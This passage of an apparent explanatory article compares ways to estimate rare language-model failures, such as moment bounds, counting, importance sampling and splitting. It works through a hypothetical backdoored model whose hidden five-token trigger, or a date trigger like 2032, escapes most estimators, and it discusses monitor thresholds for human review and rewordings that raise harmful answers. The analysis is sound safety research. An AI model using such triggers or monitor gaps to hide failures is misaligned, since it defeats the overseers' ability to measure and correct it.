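The sub-Gaussian bound is false because the trigger is more common than its assumption allows. The 52% of samples that contain no triggered input don't reveal this.

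Gaussian extrapolation and importance sampling agree because both measure only the failures in the Gaussian tail, but their agreement could easily reassure a developer. With a good proposal distribution for those failures, the importance sampler would report a relative error of about 10% after 570 samples. If the developer then trained the model on the failing inputs the sampler found, and this removed every failure that occurs without the trigger, the failure rate would fall by only 3%.

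Splitting has the same problem in most runs. If each run starts with 1,000 inputs, about one run in 100 includes a triggered input. That input survives every round and the method keeps copying it, so the final estimate is around 10⁻³, or 100 times too high. The other 99 runs give roughly 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

Fitting a heavier-tailed distribution would not correct the extrapolation. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 64 times too high, and a sample kurtosis close to 3 gives no reason to choose it. If the trigger did not exist, the same data would be just as likely, and the Gaussian estimate would be right.

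### What if gradients lead to the trigger?

The importance samplers that Wu and Hilton tested follow the target token's logit, not the margin. Now suppose each of the five trigger tokens, even on its own, raises the target's logit and its strongest competitor's logit by the same amount. The margin's distribution does not change, so the moment bounds, the counting limit and the Gaussian estimate stay the same. But the gradient of the target's logit now points to all five tokens.

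Suppose the sampler responds by choosing each trigger token 80% of the time instead of 10%, and leaves the other tokens alone. All five then appear together in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its samples. Each of those samples has weight (0.1/0.8)⁵ = 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate averages

0.328 × 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

About 205 samples give a relative error of 10%, whereas ordinary sampling needs nearly 10 million. This estimate leaves out most of the failures in the Gaussian tail, but they make up only 3% of the total.

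A search that follows the same gradients finds a triggered input after about three tries. Suppose the tester then works out which five tokens matter, keeps them, and redraws the rest of the input 1,000 times. If the model fails on every redraw, the failure probability is at least 9.95 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. Together with the upper limit from counting, this puts the failure probability between about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Neither limit requires an assumption about the shape of the margin's distribution.

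### What does each method need and cost?

Parulekar and Liu timed four of the estimators on the benchmark's 2-layer model. The table gives median times for one target token. For the two methods that work on stored activations, the times exclude recording those activations, which all target tokens share.

| Method | Needs | Cost | Guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment bound | Exact moments, or proven limits on them | Under a second for one margin, once the moments are known | Upper bound for every distribution with those moments | Far too high for rare events |
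| Counting | Samples from D and a test for failure | About 3/p clean runs to certify a probability p | Upper limit at a chosen confidence | Too high when failures are much rarer than 1 in n |
| Importance sampling | A proposal that reaches the failures, and the exact weight of each sample | 72 seconds (gradient method) or 132 seconds (random walk) | A weak lower limit, if the estimate is unbiased | Too low, often zero, when it misses a route to failure |
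| Adversarial search | A score to follow, or skilled people | Depends on the search budget | Proof that a failure exists | Misses failures that its score does not lead to |
| Gaussian fit | Recorded margins | Almost nothing after sampling | None | Too low if the tail is heavier than a Gaussian's |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Final activations and the weights that produce logits | 1.3 seconds | None | Usually too high, most of all for the rarest tokens |
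| Activation splitting | The same, and an assumed distribution of activations | 408 seconds | None | Centred closer to the truth, but sometimes thousands of times too low |

These differences matter when nobody knows in advance which token to worry about. At those speeds, estimating all 48,262 tokens one after another would take about 18 hours with Quadratic Logit Decomposition, 40 days with the gradient importance sampler, and 228 days with activation splitting. Counting covers every token with the same set of runs, because each run shows which token ranked highest.

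Angell and colleagues need access to a model's weights to build their less safe version of it. They suggest that future work might need only the model's output probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answer.

### What happens when the inputs change?

All these numbers describe inputs drawn from the distribution D. The main reason Hilton gives for caring about rare failures is that a shift in the input distribution can make them much more common. Suppose that in deployment the trigger appears on 1% of inputs, 1,000 times as often as in testing. The margin's mean then rises from −10 to −9.9 and its standard deviation from 2 to 2.22.

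| Method | Old number | Still true? | Recomputed with the new moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from the mean and variance | 3.8% | Yes | 4.8% |
| Bound with the kurtosis | 0.35% | No | 1.4% |
| Counting | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | No | – |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | No | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The old two-moment bound still holds only because it was so loose. It would be false if the trigger appeared on more than 3.8% of inputs. The kurtosis bound, recalculated with the new kurtosis of 5.9, is 1.4%, about a third higher than the true rate of 1.0%. A moment bound can be quite accurate once failures are common enough to affect the moments noticeably.

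A moment bound has the advantage of covering every input distribution that gives the margin the same moments, however different the inputs are. When the distribution shifts, the counting limit has to be multiplied by k, the largest factor by which any input becomes more likely. If the shift leaves the margin's mean and variance unchanged, the two-moment bound stays at 1/26, which is lower than the counting limit once k is above about 840.

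It is hard to know whether the moments have stayed the same. A developer who records margins in deployment can check this, but can also see directly which margins are positive.

Developers can instead allow in advance for some movement in the moments. Suppose the mean margin may rise by one standard deviation and the variance may double. Then t² falls from 25 to 16/2 = 8, and the two-moment bound rises from 1/26 to 1/9, or 11%. The Gaussian estimate rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.23%, a factor of about 8,000. Small errors in the moments therefore change the loose bound by a much smaller factor than they change the extrapolation.

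Real shifts can be much larger, even without an attacker. Angell and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer to some requests by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more often. A bound on the original request's risk would not cover users who phrased it differently.

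Hilton's example of a model triggered by the year 2032 is worse still. From that date, every up-to-date newspaper contains the trigger, and the margin could be positive on nearly every input that contains one. Moments measured on today's newspapers do not bound the failure rate after that date.

The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the input distribution by adding noise to the training data. In the extreme case, every possible input is equally likely, so any catastrophic input has a non-zero probability. But for 30-token inputs and the benchmark's vocabulary, each particular input would have a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. The Center also warns that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution might be highly unrealistic, though it thinks making a model safer on random inputs might still make it safer in practice.

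### What can a loose bound be used for?

A certified upper bound could be used to check other estimates, since any estimate above it is wrong. On the benchmark, this check would rarely catch anything, because an estimate for a token with probability 10⁻⁷ would have to be about 385,000 times too high to exceed the bound of 1/26. The check can never catch an underestimate, which is the more dangerous error. A sample of 65,536 inputs with no failures already casts doubt on any estimate well above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Nobody appears to have tried the check on language models.

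Loose bounds are more useful when the tolerable rate is a few percent. Li and colleagues invert their formula to find how far a threshold must be from the mean to guarantee a given rate.

| Highest acceptable rate | Mean and variance only | Kurtosis at most 3 | Exactly Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 2.68 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 3.88 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 6.76 | 3.09 |

Suppose a monitor gives each message a suspicion score and sends high-scoring ones to a human reviewer. If the scores of harmless messages have a kurtosis of at most 3, a threshold 3.88 standard deviations above their mean sends at most 1% of harmless messages to the reviewer. For Gaussian scores, 2.33 standard deviations would be enough. The higher threshold works for any distribution within the kurtosis limit, but harmful messages that score between the two thresholds go unreviewed. Li and colleagues prove that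 these thresholds hold but do not test them on a monitor.

Repetition can also turn a loose bound into a strong one. *Median-of-means*, a standard way to estimate an average from heavy-tailed data, splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. The median can be badly wrong only if about half the block averages are. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block's average is off by two or more of its standard deviations with probability at most 1/4. Li and colleagues lower this bound to about 2/11 for large blocks. With 50 blocks, the bound on the chance that the median is off by that much then falls from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 430,000. A developer could use this to estimate a margin's mean, but would first need limits on the margin's variance and kurtosis that do not come from the same sample.

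Researchers have also used moment bounds as training targets. In Cantelli's bound, 1/(1 + t²), t is the average margin divided by its standard deviation, so lowering the bound moves the typical input further from failure relative to that spread. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues did this for two-class classifiers in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002). They took the mean and covariance of each class as known and minimised the highest misclassification probability that any distributions with those moments allow.

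*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to classifiers that combine many weaker ones, called voters. The margin is the average vote, counting a correct vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Suppose a randomly chosen voter is wrong 40% of the time and two random voters disagree 47% of the time. The margin then has mean 0.2 and variance 0.02, so by Cantelli's inequality the combined vote's error is at most 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2²), or 33%. The usual bound, twice the average voter's error, is 80%.

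Germain and colleagues' training algorithm, MinCq, chooses the voters' weights by solving a quadratic program that essentially minimises this bound. Its results were very competitive with the standard methods AdaBoost and support vector machines. They also found that the bound was a good indicator of the vote's actual error, so it could guide training without being tight. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) is less positive about using this form of the bound as a guarantee, describing it as impractical to estimate and optimise from data because some of the unknown quantities are in the denominator.

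The closest proposal for large neural networks, described earlier, is to train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. One version, from the Alignment Research Center, estimates this probability by approximating each layer's activations with a Gaussian. A moment bound could replace the Gaussian estimate. Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way.

Such training might not remove the hidden trigger. Suppose it lowers the average margin from −10 to −20, with the same standard deviation of 2, but triggered inputs still fail. Cantelli's bound drops from 3.8% to 1.0%, and the failures in the Gaussian tail nearly disappear, but the total failure rate falls only from 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁵. To rule out a trigger this common, Cantelli's bound must be below 10⁻⁵. At the same standard deviation, that requires exact moments and an average margin of about −632.
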